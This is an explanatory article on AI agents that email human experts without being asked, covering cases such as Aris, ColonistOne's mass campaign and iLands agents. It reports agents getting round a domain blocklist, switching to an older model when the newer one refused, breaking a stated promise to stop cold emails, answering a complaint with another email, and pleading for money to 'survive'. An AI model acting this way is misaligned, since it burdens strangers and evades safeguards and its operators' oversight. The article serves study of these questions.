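# AI agents that contact human experts for their opinions

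## What it means for an AI agent to consult an expert

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as web search, memory and email that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents write to a specialist they have had no contact with to ask for an opinion when they cannot answer a question from sources they treat as reliable. Philosophers and AI researchers began receiving such messages in 2026, along with many that looked similar but were not requests of this kind.

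The practice has no settled name. "Unsolicited consultation" fits it well enough, and a message counts as one if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent decided to ask. No person told it to.
2. The message asks for a judgement, as opposed to a sale, a donation or a favour.
3. The expert had not agreed beforehand to receive questions of this kind.

The word "decided" implies nothing about an inner life. Some person always chose the model, wrote its instructions and connected a mailbox, but the agent decided to send the email if no person chose to put the question to a stranger. If a journalist tells an agent to find three virologists and ask them about a new variant, the journalist decided to ask, even though the agent picks the names. If the journalist writes only "find out whether this claim holds up", and the agent then emails a virologist, the agent decided. Many real instructions are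 vaguer than either of these, such as "do whatever you need to do". It seems right to count an email that follows from such an instruction as the agent's decision too, since the person who wrote it may not have thought of emailing anyone.

A judgement is something the expert has to form, such as which of two conflicting trials to believe or whether an argument works. A request for a PDF does not require one. A public address on a university page invites correspondence in general, but it does not amount to prior agreement to anything more specific.

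### Near cases

An agent that asks its own user to clarify something is not consulting a stranger, because whoever sets up an agent has agreed to hear from it. One example is Aris, an experimental agent that the Stanford student Alexander Yue built in February 2026. The activity log in an early copy of its public page, Aris (2026), in *Aris*, shows that it failed three times to get past a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep automated programs out) on LinkedIn, emailed Yue for help, and learned from his reply that it had also used the wrong login procedure. Much the same is true when a customer-service agent hands a billing dispute to a human colleague whose job is to answer. A specialist who joins a paid marketplace has given standing consent, meaning agreement in advance to receive questions of a stated kind. An agent that finds an expert there is therefore not making an unsolicited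 approach, even if it alone chose what to ask and when.

Interviews that people commission don't count as an AI agent consulting an expert, for two reasons. In Scientific American's *Can a generative AI agent accurately mimic my personality*, a journalist spent nearly two hours answering an AI interviewer's questions about vaccines, policing and coping with stress. Researchers from Stanford, Google DeepMind and other institutions had designed the interview, and the journalist took part willingly.

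Requests for money or help are harder to classify when they arrive as intellectual correspondence. According to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*, an agent wanted Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI and philanthropy, to help pay for its continued existence, and told him that he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics". Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*, reports that another agent, Pip, offered the philosopher Henry Shevlin a daily diary entry for $25. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes a message from Clips, an agent on the platform iLands that had written an essay for a philosophy competition. The competition required every entry to have a human custodian with a real name and email address. Clips wanted help with this rule, a favour that hardly drew on Weinberg's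 expertise in philosophy.

A workable test is to ask which reply would have satisfied the sender. If a payment would have and an opinion would not, the message is a solicitation, even if it opens with a learned paragraph. Recipients often cannot see the sender's goal, but the agent that emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier disclosed its own. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the email. The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet into $10, a goal that is reason to examine any question from such an agent closely.

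Some messages are borderline consultations. "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, wrote to Cameron Berg, who studies whether AI systems report experiences, and asked whether its "first-person access" could be useful to his programme. The agent was mostly offering testimony, but it also asked Berg to judge whether that testimony was worth having, so the message probably counts as a consultation, though barely.

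### What an agent consists of

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps. This definition is correct but leaves out most of what matters once an agent starts writing to people.

The *model* takes in text and produces text. It has no mailbox, and it keeps nothing between sessions unless something outside it stores the text and supplies it again. An ordinary computer program, called the *harness*, does this. The harness also reads the model's output for requests such as "search for this", carries them out and returns the results. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) holds that an agent's performance depends on the harness as well as on the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. (The research harness in that paper is unrelated to Yue's agent, despite the name.) A harness need not be elaborate, and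 Yue wrote his in 306 lines of code.

The agent's current public page, Aris (2026), lists the remaining parts. The model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A scheduling service on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, starts the program at intervals. Each time, the agent reads its *memory* (a folder of plain text files), does some work, saves the changed files and stops. Its *tools* let it browse the web, run code, publish files and send email.

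In 60 responses that the agent collected from its own model, the model answered as Aris when it was given the memory files and introduced itself as Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, when it was not. When a stored finding was wrong, the model repeated it as established fact without checking the method behind it. The experiments were small and the agent was both subject and experimenter, so they settle little, but the mechanism is plausible. It matters for consultation because an expert's reply survives only as a note in such a file, and later sessions will treat that note as fact.

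The *mailbox* is two tools, one for sending email and one for reading it, and an agent can have the first without the second. Aris built its email reader only in its ninth session. The *budget* is the other limit. Yue's agent started with $100 of credit on 25 February. Two days and twelve sessions later it had $61.39, and a later copy of its page shows about $3.82. The last two sessions in the early log cost roughly $7 and $4. An agent that pays for every page it reads has some reason to prefer sending one short email to a person who already knows the literature, although that person then does most of the work the email creates.

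The last part is the *instructions*, the standing text that sets out the model's purpose and limits. The agent that wrote to Schneier listed three rules among its equipment, none of which addresses whether it may write to strangers: it must not borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or get round identity checks, or claim to be human.

### From an open question to a sent email

Suppose somebody asks an agent whether a warning about combining two drugs is out of date. The harness combines the instructions, memory files, tool descriptions and question into one long text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request for a web search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. After a dozen rounds, the text contains two reviews with conflicting conclusions and nothing that shows which is right.

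At this point the model can request another search, report that the evidence is split, ask the person who set the task a question, or write an email to the author of one of the reviews. The harness handles both the email and the search as function calls. Which output the model produces next depends on its instructions, the habits it learned in training, and what the text already contains, such as an author's email address printed in a review.

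The model then writes an address, a subject line and a message, and the harness sends the email. An operator who wants emails checked before they are sent has to make the harness hold them until a person approves them. Otherwise the expert is the first person to read the email. The agent saves a note that it is waiting for a reply, and the session ends. A reply will have an effect only if a later session opens the mailbox, matches the reply to the note and still has the credit to act on it.

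### Yue's agent and Henry Shevlin

Aris did this with a question about itself. In Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Yue says he wanted to see what a model does with broad capabilities, lasting memory, web access and a finite balance, and that he told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do" and "who it will become". Aris took up philosophy of mind, and within its first twelve sessions it had worked through eight approaches to the question of what it was, from Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat to Anil Seth's theory that consciousness is rooted in biological survival. It wrote that it was "agnostic" on whether it had experiences. On 27 February it recorded in its log that the reading was complete and that it was shifting to "writing and engagement".

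Late that month Shevlin, then at the University of Cambridge, received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender introduced itself as a language model with persistent memory, discussed his recent paper on how to interpret the minds of AI systems, and said, "I'm writing because your work addresses questions I actually face". The agent also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, neither of whom answered. Shevlin had not agreed to anything beforehand, and according to Yue, nobody told the agent to contact him. It is less clear whether the email asked for a judgement. It engaged with Shevlin's argument and invited a response but did not ask him a specific question, so this well-known case fits the definition only loosely.

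For most of a month, no outsider could confirm even that an agent had decided to write the email. flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox* objected that the only evidence for an AI author was the email's own claim, and Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* pointed out that a person might have prompted an agent to write it. Both were right at the time. Yue then came forward on X. His word and a public repository are much better evidence than the email's claim, but the repository's front page, where the agent explains that it named itself Aris after Aristotle, does not mention Shevlin. The link comes from Faisal's later article, which draws on a Financial Times profile and names Aris as the sender.

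Shevlin replied, but apparently his reply never reached the model. Yue told Fast Company that the agent was unable to read it, perhaps because of an error. Faisal said the agent had used up its token budget, the cap on how much text it could process. Neither explanation fits the log well, since by 27 February Aris had read at least one email from Yue and still had more than half its money, but much depends on when Shevlin answered. Either way, he spent time on a considered reply that the agent did not use.

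Neither man treats the email as a sign of consciousness. Yue warned against personifying agents too much. Shevlin argues that models talk about consciousness because people do so a great deal and models learn from what people write. The email is evidence of consciousness only to the extent that an unconscious model would have been less likely to write it, and a model with no experience, but with a memory full of Nagel and Seth, would have written much the same email. Even so, in the Financial Times Shevlin put the chance that existing models have some form of consciousness at roughly 20 percent.

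Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, made the point more forcefully in an exchange with Shevlin that Futurism reported. He argued that Claude is in effect following an instruction to play a humble and curious assistant who is unsure of its own consciousness, and that it could equally well play a different character. The agent's own experiments suggest that the persona may be less free to vary than Birch implied, at least without retraining. In 30 responses, the model was told to play "Dogma", a character certain of being conscious. It took on the new name, goals and voice, but when asked about consciousness it dropped the part and gave its usual uncertain answer. The same result also strengthens Birch's main objection, because it suggests that the thoughtful doubt in the email was already in the model and owed little to anything the agent had read.

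### The four parties

An email like this involves four parties. The *developer*, here Anthropic, trains the model. The *operator*, Yue, sets up and runs the agent. The *agent* sends the message, and the *contacted expert*, Shevlin, receives it because of what he knows. Iason Gabriel's team at Google DeepMind uses a similar division into AI system, user, developer and society, according to *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile in the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网. "Society" is too broad a category for unsolicited consultation, because the burden falls on one specific person who does not use the product and has no contract with anyone involved.

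An agent's ability to take an action is different from *authorisation*, the operator's permission for that kind of action. Yue granted Aris both wholesale, and even let it rewrite its own instructions. Other operators may connect a mailbox for one purpose and never consider whether the agent may use it to write to strangers. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* discusses an agent that published hostile blog posts. Six days later, someone claiming to be its operator denied having directed the attacks and shared a set of instructions with nothing obviously hostile in them. If that account is true, the agent was able to publish the posts although nobody had decided to allow it.

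Someone has to decide when an agent should write to a stranger at all, since it is sometimes right to end a search by reporting that the evidence is split. They also have to decide whom the agent should pick and how much one person's answer should change its conclusion. It is unclear what an expert agrees to by replying, and what the sender should first disclose about who runs the agent and what the answer is for. The wording of a question can also bias the answer, and an agent can send the same question to fifty people as easily as to one. If the advice is wrong, or the agent misreports it, any of the four parties could be to blame. Rules are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative in February 2026, and *Agents of Chaos* lists its priorities as agent identity, authorisation and security. Such standards could help Shevlin find out who is writing to him and with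 whose permission, but they may not settle how many such emails he should have to read.

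## Agents that wrote to experts in 2026

In the largest known case of unsolicited consultation, a single agent, ColonistOne, emailed more than two thousand people between June and September 2026. Jack Parnell, an AI engineer in Norfolk, England, runs it. He said in *Strange new world*, a Hindustan Times interview with him and the agent, that in February he set it to work marketing The Colony, a social network whose users are AI agents. ColonistOne had an email address and a GitHub account. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus inside Claude Code, a command-line program, and keeps its memory in files on a local disk. It costs Parnell $80 to $100 a month.

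### From marketing to technical questions

In *Introducing ColonistOne*, ColonistOne told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it was The Colony's Chief Marketing Officer and had come "to listen and learn, not to promote". A day later, in *Reducing coordination costs in AI agent communities*, it announced three software tools that would make it easier for other agents to join The Colony.

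Cold email went less well for an agent that publishes as "Colin Easton" on DEV, a site for programmers. The agent describes the attempt, and says that it is an AI, in *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, a post that was online by early June. Gmail was rejecting mail from The Colony's own domain because of the domain's low reputation, so the agent set up a second domain for outgoing mail. It used the second domain to send a story idea to Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter with around 450,000 subscribers. A bot replied that the email was AI-written, that no person would see it, and that the whole domain was now on a blocklist.

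The agent then ranked the places where cold email still worked. It put academic addresses first because most universities filter for spam but not for AI authorship. It also announced that from then on it would email only people who had written to it, but it did not keep to this. It began writing to researchers on 1 June and says it sent at most 50 letters a day, so it must have sent at least 1,900 of them after the post appeared.

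Science reported the case on 2 October. Huxiu's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长* (2026) differs slightly from Parnell on the agent's original task, which it describes as finding people interested in a project to adapt English for communication between agents. The agent started asking researchers for technical help only later. It told Hindustan Times that each letter began with something that had gone wrong in its work, then asked a researcher who studied that kind of problem whether it had just reinvented a result in the researcher's field and, if not, what it should read.

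Most likely, the agent got the mailbox and the habit of writing to strangers from its marketing job, but the questions in its letters were sincere. Given that history, the letters could have been marketing by a route that was still open. The agent's job was publicity, it had just written that universities were the easiest place to reach, and on the forum it had described a promotional visit as listening. But the letters apparently sold nothing, and a question about someone's statistical methods is a poor advertisement for a social network. The agent also sent about 50 story pitches to journalists over the same months, so it had no need to disguise publicity as a question.

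Better evidence that an agent wanted corrections would be changes it made to its code or notes after receiving them. ColonistOne keeps about 460 memory notes and says that most are rules it learned from its own mistakes, but it does not say how many of those rules, if any, came from a researcher.

### Wildlife counts and software bugs

One of the letters went to Achaz von Hardenberg, a professor at the University of Pavia in Italy who works on estimating animal populations from incomplete observations. According to iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026), the agent wrote to him in August to ask whether the formulas he had developed for counting wild animals would also work for hidden defects in computer code.

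Counting ibex on a hillside is analogous to reviewing a program for bugs, because the ecologist and the reviewer both miss some and want to know how many they missed.

The simplest way to estimate this is capture–recapture. An ecologist catches and marks n₁ animals, releases them, and later catches n₂, of which m are marked. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it (m/n₂) should be close to the marked share of the whole population (n₁/N), which gives N ≈ n₁n₂/m. For software, two reviewers search the same code separately. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 bugs. Together they found 25 different bugs, so about five remain.

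This only works if the two searches are independent. Some bugs are much easier to spot than others, and both reviewers will find those. Two AI reviewers that run on the same model will probably also miss the same ones. Suppose that 14 bugs appear on both lists instead of 10. The estimated total falls to about 21, which is how many the reviewers have already found, so no bugs seem to remain even though both reviewers may have missed the same ones. It is reasonable to ask an ecologist about this, because ecologists have worked for decades on the equivalent problem of animals that avoid traps.

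However, software engineers have applied capture–recapture to design and code reviews since the early 1990s, and a search of their literature would have shown this. An ecologist could add a judgement about which of the newer wildlife models work best when observers tend to miss the same things.

### How many emails, and how many replies

Published figures for the campaign differ, partly because they count different things.

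| What was counted | Figure | Period | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 2,150 | 1 June to 3 September | Hindustan Times |
| Story pitches among them | about 50 | same | the agent, to Hindustan Times |
| Researchers who replied | about 60 | not given | Hindustan Times |
| Different addresses | 2,142 | 1 June to 22 September | the agent's own tally, in Huxiu |
| Addresses at academic domains | 1,036 | same | the agent's own tally, in Huxiu |
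| Scholars who corresponded with it | 45, several of whom wrote first | same | the agent's own tally, in Huxiu |

If 2,150 emails went to 2,142 addresses, nearly everyone got only one. The agent kept writing to some of the people who answered, so the 2,150 must exclude those later messages.

The agent said that almost all its letters went to researchers, but only 1,036 of the addresses, fewer than half, belong to academic domains. Some researchers work for companies or public institutes, and others use private addresses. The counting method may also have missed some university addresses, since a filter for endings such as .edu or .ac.uk would exclude the University of Pavia, whose addresses have neither. So 1,036 is probably too low as a count of academics. Huxiu's summary of the Science report gives a vaguer and lower figure, "hundreds" of researchers.

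Sixty replies to 2,150 emails is a reply rate of 2.8 percent. Forty-five correspondents from 2,142 addresses is 2.1 percent, or slightly less excluding the people who wrote first. The difference of 15 may be people who replied only to refuse. Even if all 60 had academic addresses, the reply rate among those addresses would be 5.8 percent.

For comparison, the researcher Eugene Vinitsky writes in a guide to cold emailing that a 10 percent response rate would not be unusual. This is one person's rule of thumb, for people who choose their recipients with some care. The comparison cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to the sender being an AI and how much is due to it writing to two thousand people.

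Running the campaign for three months cost Parnell roughly $250 to $300, or $4 to $5 per reply. That excludes the time of the 2,090 recipients who did not reply but still had to at least open or delete the email.

### Reactions, and the missing logs

Some recipients were angry, and some told the agent not to write again. Others discussed its question or tried to break it. Parnell says the agent struck up friendships with academics. ColonistOne says dozens of them answered in detail and several told it plainly that it was wrong, which it called the most useful thing anyone could do for it. These are the sender's impressions, and they leave out people who were irritated by the letter and closed it without replying.

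One professor complained to Parnell. The agent, ColonistOne, then emailed the professor to say that this was the wrong "escalation strategy". Parnell told the story with some affection and said ColonistOne was "a bit upset" but generally very polite. The story looks worse from the professor's side, because writing to the human in charge is about the only remedy a recipient has, and here it led to another email from the agent. ColonistOne also said that it has never written again to people who told it they did not want its letters. That is consistent with this story only if the professor's complaint to Parnell did not count as telling ColonistOne.

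Most of the records that could show why the agent wrote are gone, because its system deletes the detailed log of each session after 30 days. When Hindustan Times asked why it had stopped in early September, ColonistOne answered that it could no longer check what it had been considering. Its notes contained no decision to stop and no such instruction from Parnell, and it had just not started another round.

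ColonistOne's account of why it began has the same weakness. It says it wanted "to be corrected by people who know more than I do", but a model wrote that sentence from notes months later, and the logs from June no longer exist. By the time Science published its report, the 30-day limit had passed for every session that ended before 2 September, which is nearly the whole campaign.

It is uncertain which model wrote a given letter. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 when ColonistOne posted about its software tools, and on Opus 4.7 when Easton described the blocked domain. The agent told Hindustan Times that when the main model refuses a request, the system can quietly switch to an older model and continue. The older model performed about 4 percent of the logged steps from late July to late September. Some of those steps may have been letters that the newer model had declined to write, but this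 probably can't be checked now.

The agent runs only when Parnell starts a session, and he says he let the emailing continue because he wanted to give it "creative autonomy". So he knew about the emails, at least after a while, and could have stopped them at any time. He found the agent's use of the mailbox "rather unexpected". If that is right, the letters were the agent's own choice. But he has a reason to tell it this way, since an agent that writes to scientists unprompted is good publicity for a social network of agents.

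### iLands and the need for tokens

A week before the Science report, Nature reported on emails that came mostly from agents on iLands, a US platform launched on 27 July. On 25 September, the date Mint (2026) gives for Nature's report, the platform displayed a count of more than 81,000 active agents. Inc. Russia's account of the Nature report gives the founders' figure of about 70,000. Users can create an agent without programming skills by choosing its name, avatar, purpose and personality. A language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek then runs the agent.

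Each agent spends tokens, virtual units that pay for its use of AI tools. When they run out, the agent goes dormant. Its user can buy more, or the agent can try to earn them by selling services, which range from music and websites to research reports. This arrangement probably leads to sales emails, because a model that has a shrinking balance in its context, a list of things it can sell and a way to send messages will tend to write to people who might pay. The need is less urgent than some of the emails suggest, since users still buy about 80 percent of the tokens and dormant agents are not deleted.

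Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and ethics, received more than 50 emails from iLands agents in a single week. They usually began by discussing his research. According to Inc. Russia, some then asked questions, but most asked for a donation or offered a paid service. Huxiu instead describes emails that asked a question and then requested money. The two accounts therefore differ on how many of the emails were consultations. Sebo answered none of them because there were too many and he did not know how one should respond.

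The same pattern appeared outside universities. DB Pro, a company that makes database software, had mentioned its product in an online thread with more than a thousand comments. Two iLands agents found the comment, read the company's website, worked out the founder's email address and wrote to him. One accurately described where the product stood among its competitors before offering research briefs, and the other criticised its pricing before offering marketing help. These openings took some real work, but their purpose was to sell the agents' services. Both agents said without prompting that they were AI.

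iLands says that its protections include anti-spam filters. Fifty emails is about one for every 1,600 agents on the platform, and they seem to have come from many different agents. If each agent wrote to Sebo once, a filter that limits how much any single agent sends would have let all 50 through. A limit on how many agents may write to the same person would have stopped most of them. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, also concedes that the platform cannot guarantee its agents will never behave maliciously, especially if users try to make them.

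An iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for his data on potentially fraudulent research papers, to use in a project of its own. It identified itself as an AI and promised not to pass the data on. Barnett declined because the data was sensitive and he could not tell where it would end up or who would benefit. He also wondered who should get the credit for research that an agent produces. The agent asked for data rather than an opinion, so this was not strictly a consultation, but such a request raises much the same doubts about the sender.

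An agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, an AI-generated portrait for $20, with an emotional explanation that the money would help it "survive". Walsh was mostly amused, but he raised the more serious worry that agents that depend on resources may come to act against people's interests to get them. The offer is weak evidence for that, but the token system gives an agent a standing reason to seek something from whoever it writes to.

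Chen told Nature that she had not expected agents to look for research partners and knew of none that had succeeded. Her surprise about this is believable, but it is harder to believe that the platform's designers did not expect agents in need of income to write to strangers.

### The emails to Cameron Berg and Toby Ord

A New York Times report publicized both the agent "Isabella Cognita", which offered Cameron Berg its testimony, and the agent that asked Toby Ord for money. Articles based on that report disagree about when Berg received the email. His paper on whether language models report subjective experience came out in October 2025. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* dates the email to a couple of months later. Entrepreneur dates it to a few months after the paper in one passage and to October in another.

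Berg is very unlikely to have received the email within a few months of the paper. Entrepreneur also reports that Henry Shevlin got his email months before Berg did, and Shevlin's came in late February 2026. Isabella Cognita said that it ran on Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. If that is true, the email was sent in July at the earliest. October 2026 would fit, but Entrepreneur may have confused the month of the email with the month of the paper. The email Ord received is dated only to "this summer". It resembles the iLands appeals, and the platform was running by then, but the resemblance is the only link.

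Agents pick recipients whose work matches what they are writing about, so they seem to each recipient to be especially interested in his own subject. Berg and Sebo hear about consciousness, von Hardenberg about animal counts, and the founder of DB Pro about database clients. Schneier suspects that he hears about computer security because models' training text presents him as someone to write to about it, and he adds that people do the same. Berg has received "quite a few" emails about consciousness and takes them as a sign that these systems have "some sort of autonomous interest" in their own consciousness, but the way agents choose recipients is a simpler explanation. To support Berg's reading, one would have to show that agents bring up consciousness more often than other subjects when nothing in their instructions or memory points to it, and the emails he has received cannot establish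 that.

### Finding out who decided

The doubts about who was behind Shevlin's email apply to all of these messages. In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) described a sharp rise in promotional emails that looked to him like the result of one human instruction: find 500 people, write each of them a customised message about my project, and send it from my account. He inferred the instruction from the emails themselves. If he is right, a person can produce hundreds of learned, personal letters by typing a few lines, and could add "no human asked me to write this" to all of them just as easily.

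On the night of 20 May 2026, a correspondent called Nyx Wave began sending Giuseppe Canale, a cybersecurity psychologist, narrow technical questions about a system for monitoring AI behaviour. More than ten emails followed in under five hours, and in the last thread Nyx tried to get live access to the system. *Automated Expert Extraction* (Thimmaraju, 2026) argues that Nyx was an AI agent. Thimmaraju co-founded the company that built the monitoring system and used the system to score the emails, so the case study also demonstrates the company's product.

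Thimmaraju's clues suggest that a language model wrote the emails. They all passed through an Amazon service for automated mail, and their tone stayed the same all evening. Canale also set a trap in Italian, expecting a language model to invent a section of a document it had never seen. Nyx instead admitted that the phrase in question was its own paraphrase. Thimmaraju counts this honest answer as a sign of a language model too, in which case the trap could not have shown that the writer was human. He grants that a person might have used an agent to compose the emails. His clues can't settle this, because they only bear on whether a language model wrote the text.

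Logs are much better evidence than the word of an agent or its operator. The AI Village is a project that puts its agents' activity online. When one of its agents emailed the programmer Rob Pike, Simon Willison could reconstruct how it happened because the project's website was loading what looked like full transcripts of the agents' sessions. He saved them and went through them with a script.

A log can also show how little a person contributed to an agent's actions. A public log from ChatBotKit (2026), a platform for building agents, records a session on 29 June. A twice-daily scheduled event started the agent with the message "You are now awake. Embrace the world." The model treated this as permission to choose what to do and began by checking its files and its blog. If it had then emailed a scientist, the log would have shown that a person had scheduled the session but had not asked for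 anything in particular.

The transcript of one session may not show an order to contact people, because that order may be in the standing instructions or in a memory note from weeks before. An investigator also needs those files, preferably from someone other than the operator, who could edit them. The operator could then run the agent a hundred times from the same files, with a mailbox that delivers nothing. If the agent wrote to strangers in ninety of those runs, the original email was a predictable result of the set-up, and an operator who claimed to be surprised by it would need to explain why. The claim would be much more believable if the agent wrote to strangers in only two.

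Nobody seems to have run such a test on any of the agents here, so the cases rest on weaker evidence of varying quality. Yue's agent, which wrote to Shevlin, has a named operator and a public repository. ColonistOne has a named operator and a set of notes, but hardly any logs. Operators' testimony is useful, but they often say only that they were not paying attention. Ying Zhao, a professor in China, did not know that ChatGPT had emailed colleagues for data until it reported doing so. The man behind Velvet Vale, an AI account that joined a scholars' mailing list after the moderators had refused it, says he was unaware of most of its emails.

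On iLands, the platform created the need for money, users chose the agents' purposes and personalities, and the agents picked Sebo and Barnett. Similarly, a person set the $10 target for the agent that wrote to Schneier, and the agent apparently decided that a security expert could help it get there. The company that runs iLands could presumably say how many of its 50 agents had instructions to approach academics. No operator has come forward in the published accounts of the emails to Berg and Ord, so it remains about equally plausible that an agent chose freely to write them or that a person idly told it to.

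## When an agent should ask a stranger

An agent that cannot settle a question can act on its best guess, stop and report the doubt, or ask somebody. Decision theory treats asking like any other action. Asking takes time or money, so it is worthwhile only if the answer could lead the agent to a better action. The decision theorist Ronald Howard formalized this in 1966 using the example of a company bidding for a contract. He calculated the most the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. This amount, called the *value of information*, is the company's expected profit with the answer minus its expected profit without it.

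### A worked example

Suppose an agent has found a claim that has a 0.7 probability of being right. Acting on it gains 100 if the claim is right and loses 200 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains 0. The expected value of acting is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, which is slightly better than doing nothing, so an agent working alone acts.

Now add an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. There are four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

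| | Expert endorses the claim | Expert rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is right | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Claim is wrong | 0.03 | 0.27 |

The agent should now act only if the expert endorses the claim, which gives an expected result of 0.63 × 100 − 0.03 × 200 = 57. Without the expert, the expected result was 10, so the expert's answer is worth 47. An infallible expert would raise the expected result to 70, so no answer to this question can be worth more than 60.

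An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure of the claim. If the same expert rejects it, the claim still has a 68 percent chance of being right, just above the 67 percent at which acting breaks even. The agent would act whatever the expert said, so the opinion has no value to it. If an agent writes out of interest, with no current decision depending on the reply, the reply also has no value unless it helps with a later decision.

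All of this depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that is 95 percent sure of claims that are right only 70 percent of the time will see no value in asking, and will lose 47 on each claim. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a weaker model that decides when to pass its work to a stronger one, and proves a limit on the loss from bad decisions that depends on how well the weaker model's confidence matches its actual success.

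### The cost to recipients

The figure of 47 applies only if the expert answers. At a reply rate of 2 percent, one letter is worth 0.02 × 47 = 0.94. If writing and sending the letter subtracts 0.05, the net gain is 0.89, so the agent sends it.

But the recipient also has to read the letter. If reading it costs the recipient 1, the total cost is 1.05 and the letter does net harm of 0.11. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it omits the largest cost because a stranger bears it. Economists call such a cost an externality.

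An agent that writes to one expert after another until somebody answers will send 50 letters on average. It gains 47 and spends 2.50, while the recipients together lose 50. An agent that sends all its letters at once does more damage. Each extra letter adds less to the chance of getting at least one reply, but letters are so cheap that the agent would send 146 before the next one was not worth 0.05. Reading those costs the recipients about three times what the answer is worth. (This treats a second opinion as worthless. Counting it would make the agent send even more.)

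Replying takes time too. A fuller rule is to send a letter only if

r × (V − w) > s + d,

where r is the chance of a reply, V is the value of the answer, w is the cost of writing the reply, s is the cost of sending the letter and d is the cost of reading it. If two minutes of reading costs 1, a twenty-minute reply costs 10, and the letter needs a reply rate above 2.8 percent to do any good overall. That is almost exactly the rate ColonistOne achieved. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers in the example are invented, but it shows how easily a cold email can fall on either side of the line.

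At two minutes each, ColonistOne's 2,150 letters would have taken about 72 hours to read. At $30 an hour, which is low for a professor, that is $2,150 of other people's time, seven or eight times what the campaign cost Parnell. If people recognised the letters and deleted them in ten seconds, the total would be about six hours. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer. A letter that resembles a serious question from a colleague probably takes longer to dismiss than obvious spam, so better writing by agents may take more time from people who never answer.

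The same rule favours sending some letters. If the claim concerns a dangerous drug combination and the stakes are a thousand times larger, one letter is worth 940 even at a 2 percent reply rate. If a well-chosen recipient raises the chance of a reply to 10 percent, the letter in the original example does net good of 2.65, after subtracting the time of everyone who reads or answers it.

### Learning to defer

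Well before agents could send email, researchers were studying when a model should hand a case to a person. In *learning to defer*, a system has a classifier, which predicts an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a way to train both together. Its examples include chest X-rays and content moderation, where an algorithm removes the obvious cases and people judge the rest.

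The training minimises the classifier's loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the cases it hands over. If the only loss is a wrong answer, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. The expert's loss can also include a charge for their time.

Training the two parts together matters because a classifier of limited capacity should leave cases that the expert handles well to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. One trained to account for the expert concentrates on the smaller group and defers to the expert on the larger.

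This method suits an expert who is always available. It would work poorly for consulting strangers, because if the expert stopped answering, the classifier would have to handle the cases it had learned to leave to the expert. The method also needs a sample of the expert's past decisions on similar cases. A moderation team produces thousands of these, but Achaz von Hardenberg, the ecologist whom ColonistOne asked about software bugs, presumably had no record of judging them.

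### Asking when more than one option remains

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

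The method has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred example situations in which the right action is known. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each one, have a language model list possible actions and score its confidence in each. Record 1 minus its confidence in the right action, so that a high number means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 15 percent, and find the value that about 85 percent of the recorded numbers do not exceed. Suppose this is 0.8.
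4. In a new situation, keep every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
5. If one action remains, do it. If several remain, ask the person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, as long as new situations resemble the examples.

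In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. It completed 74 percent of trials when it used this method to decide when to ask for help, and 38 percent when it never asked. A simpler rule that added up confidence scores did about as well, but it asked for help on 72 percent of steps, compared with 58 percent for this method. Across the paper's experiments, the method reduced human help by 10 to 24 percent.

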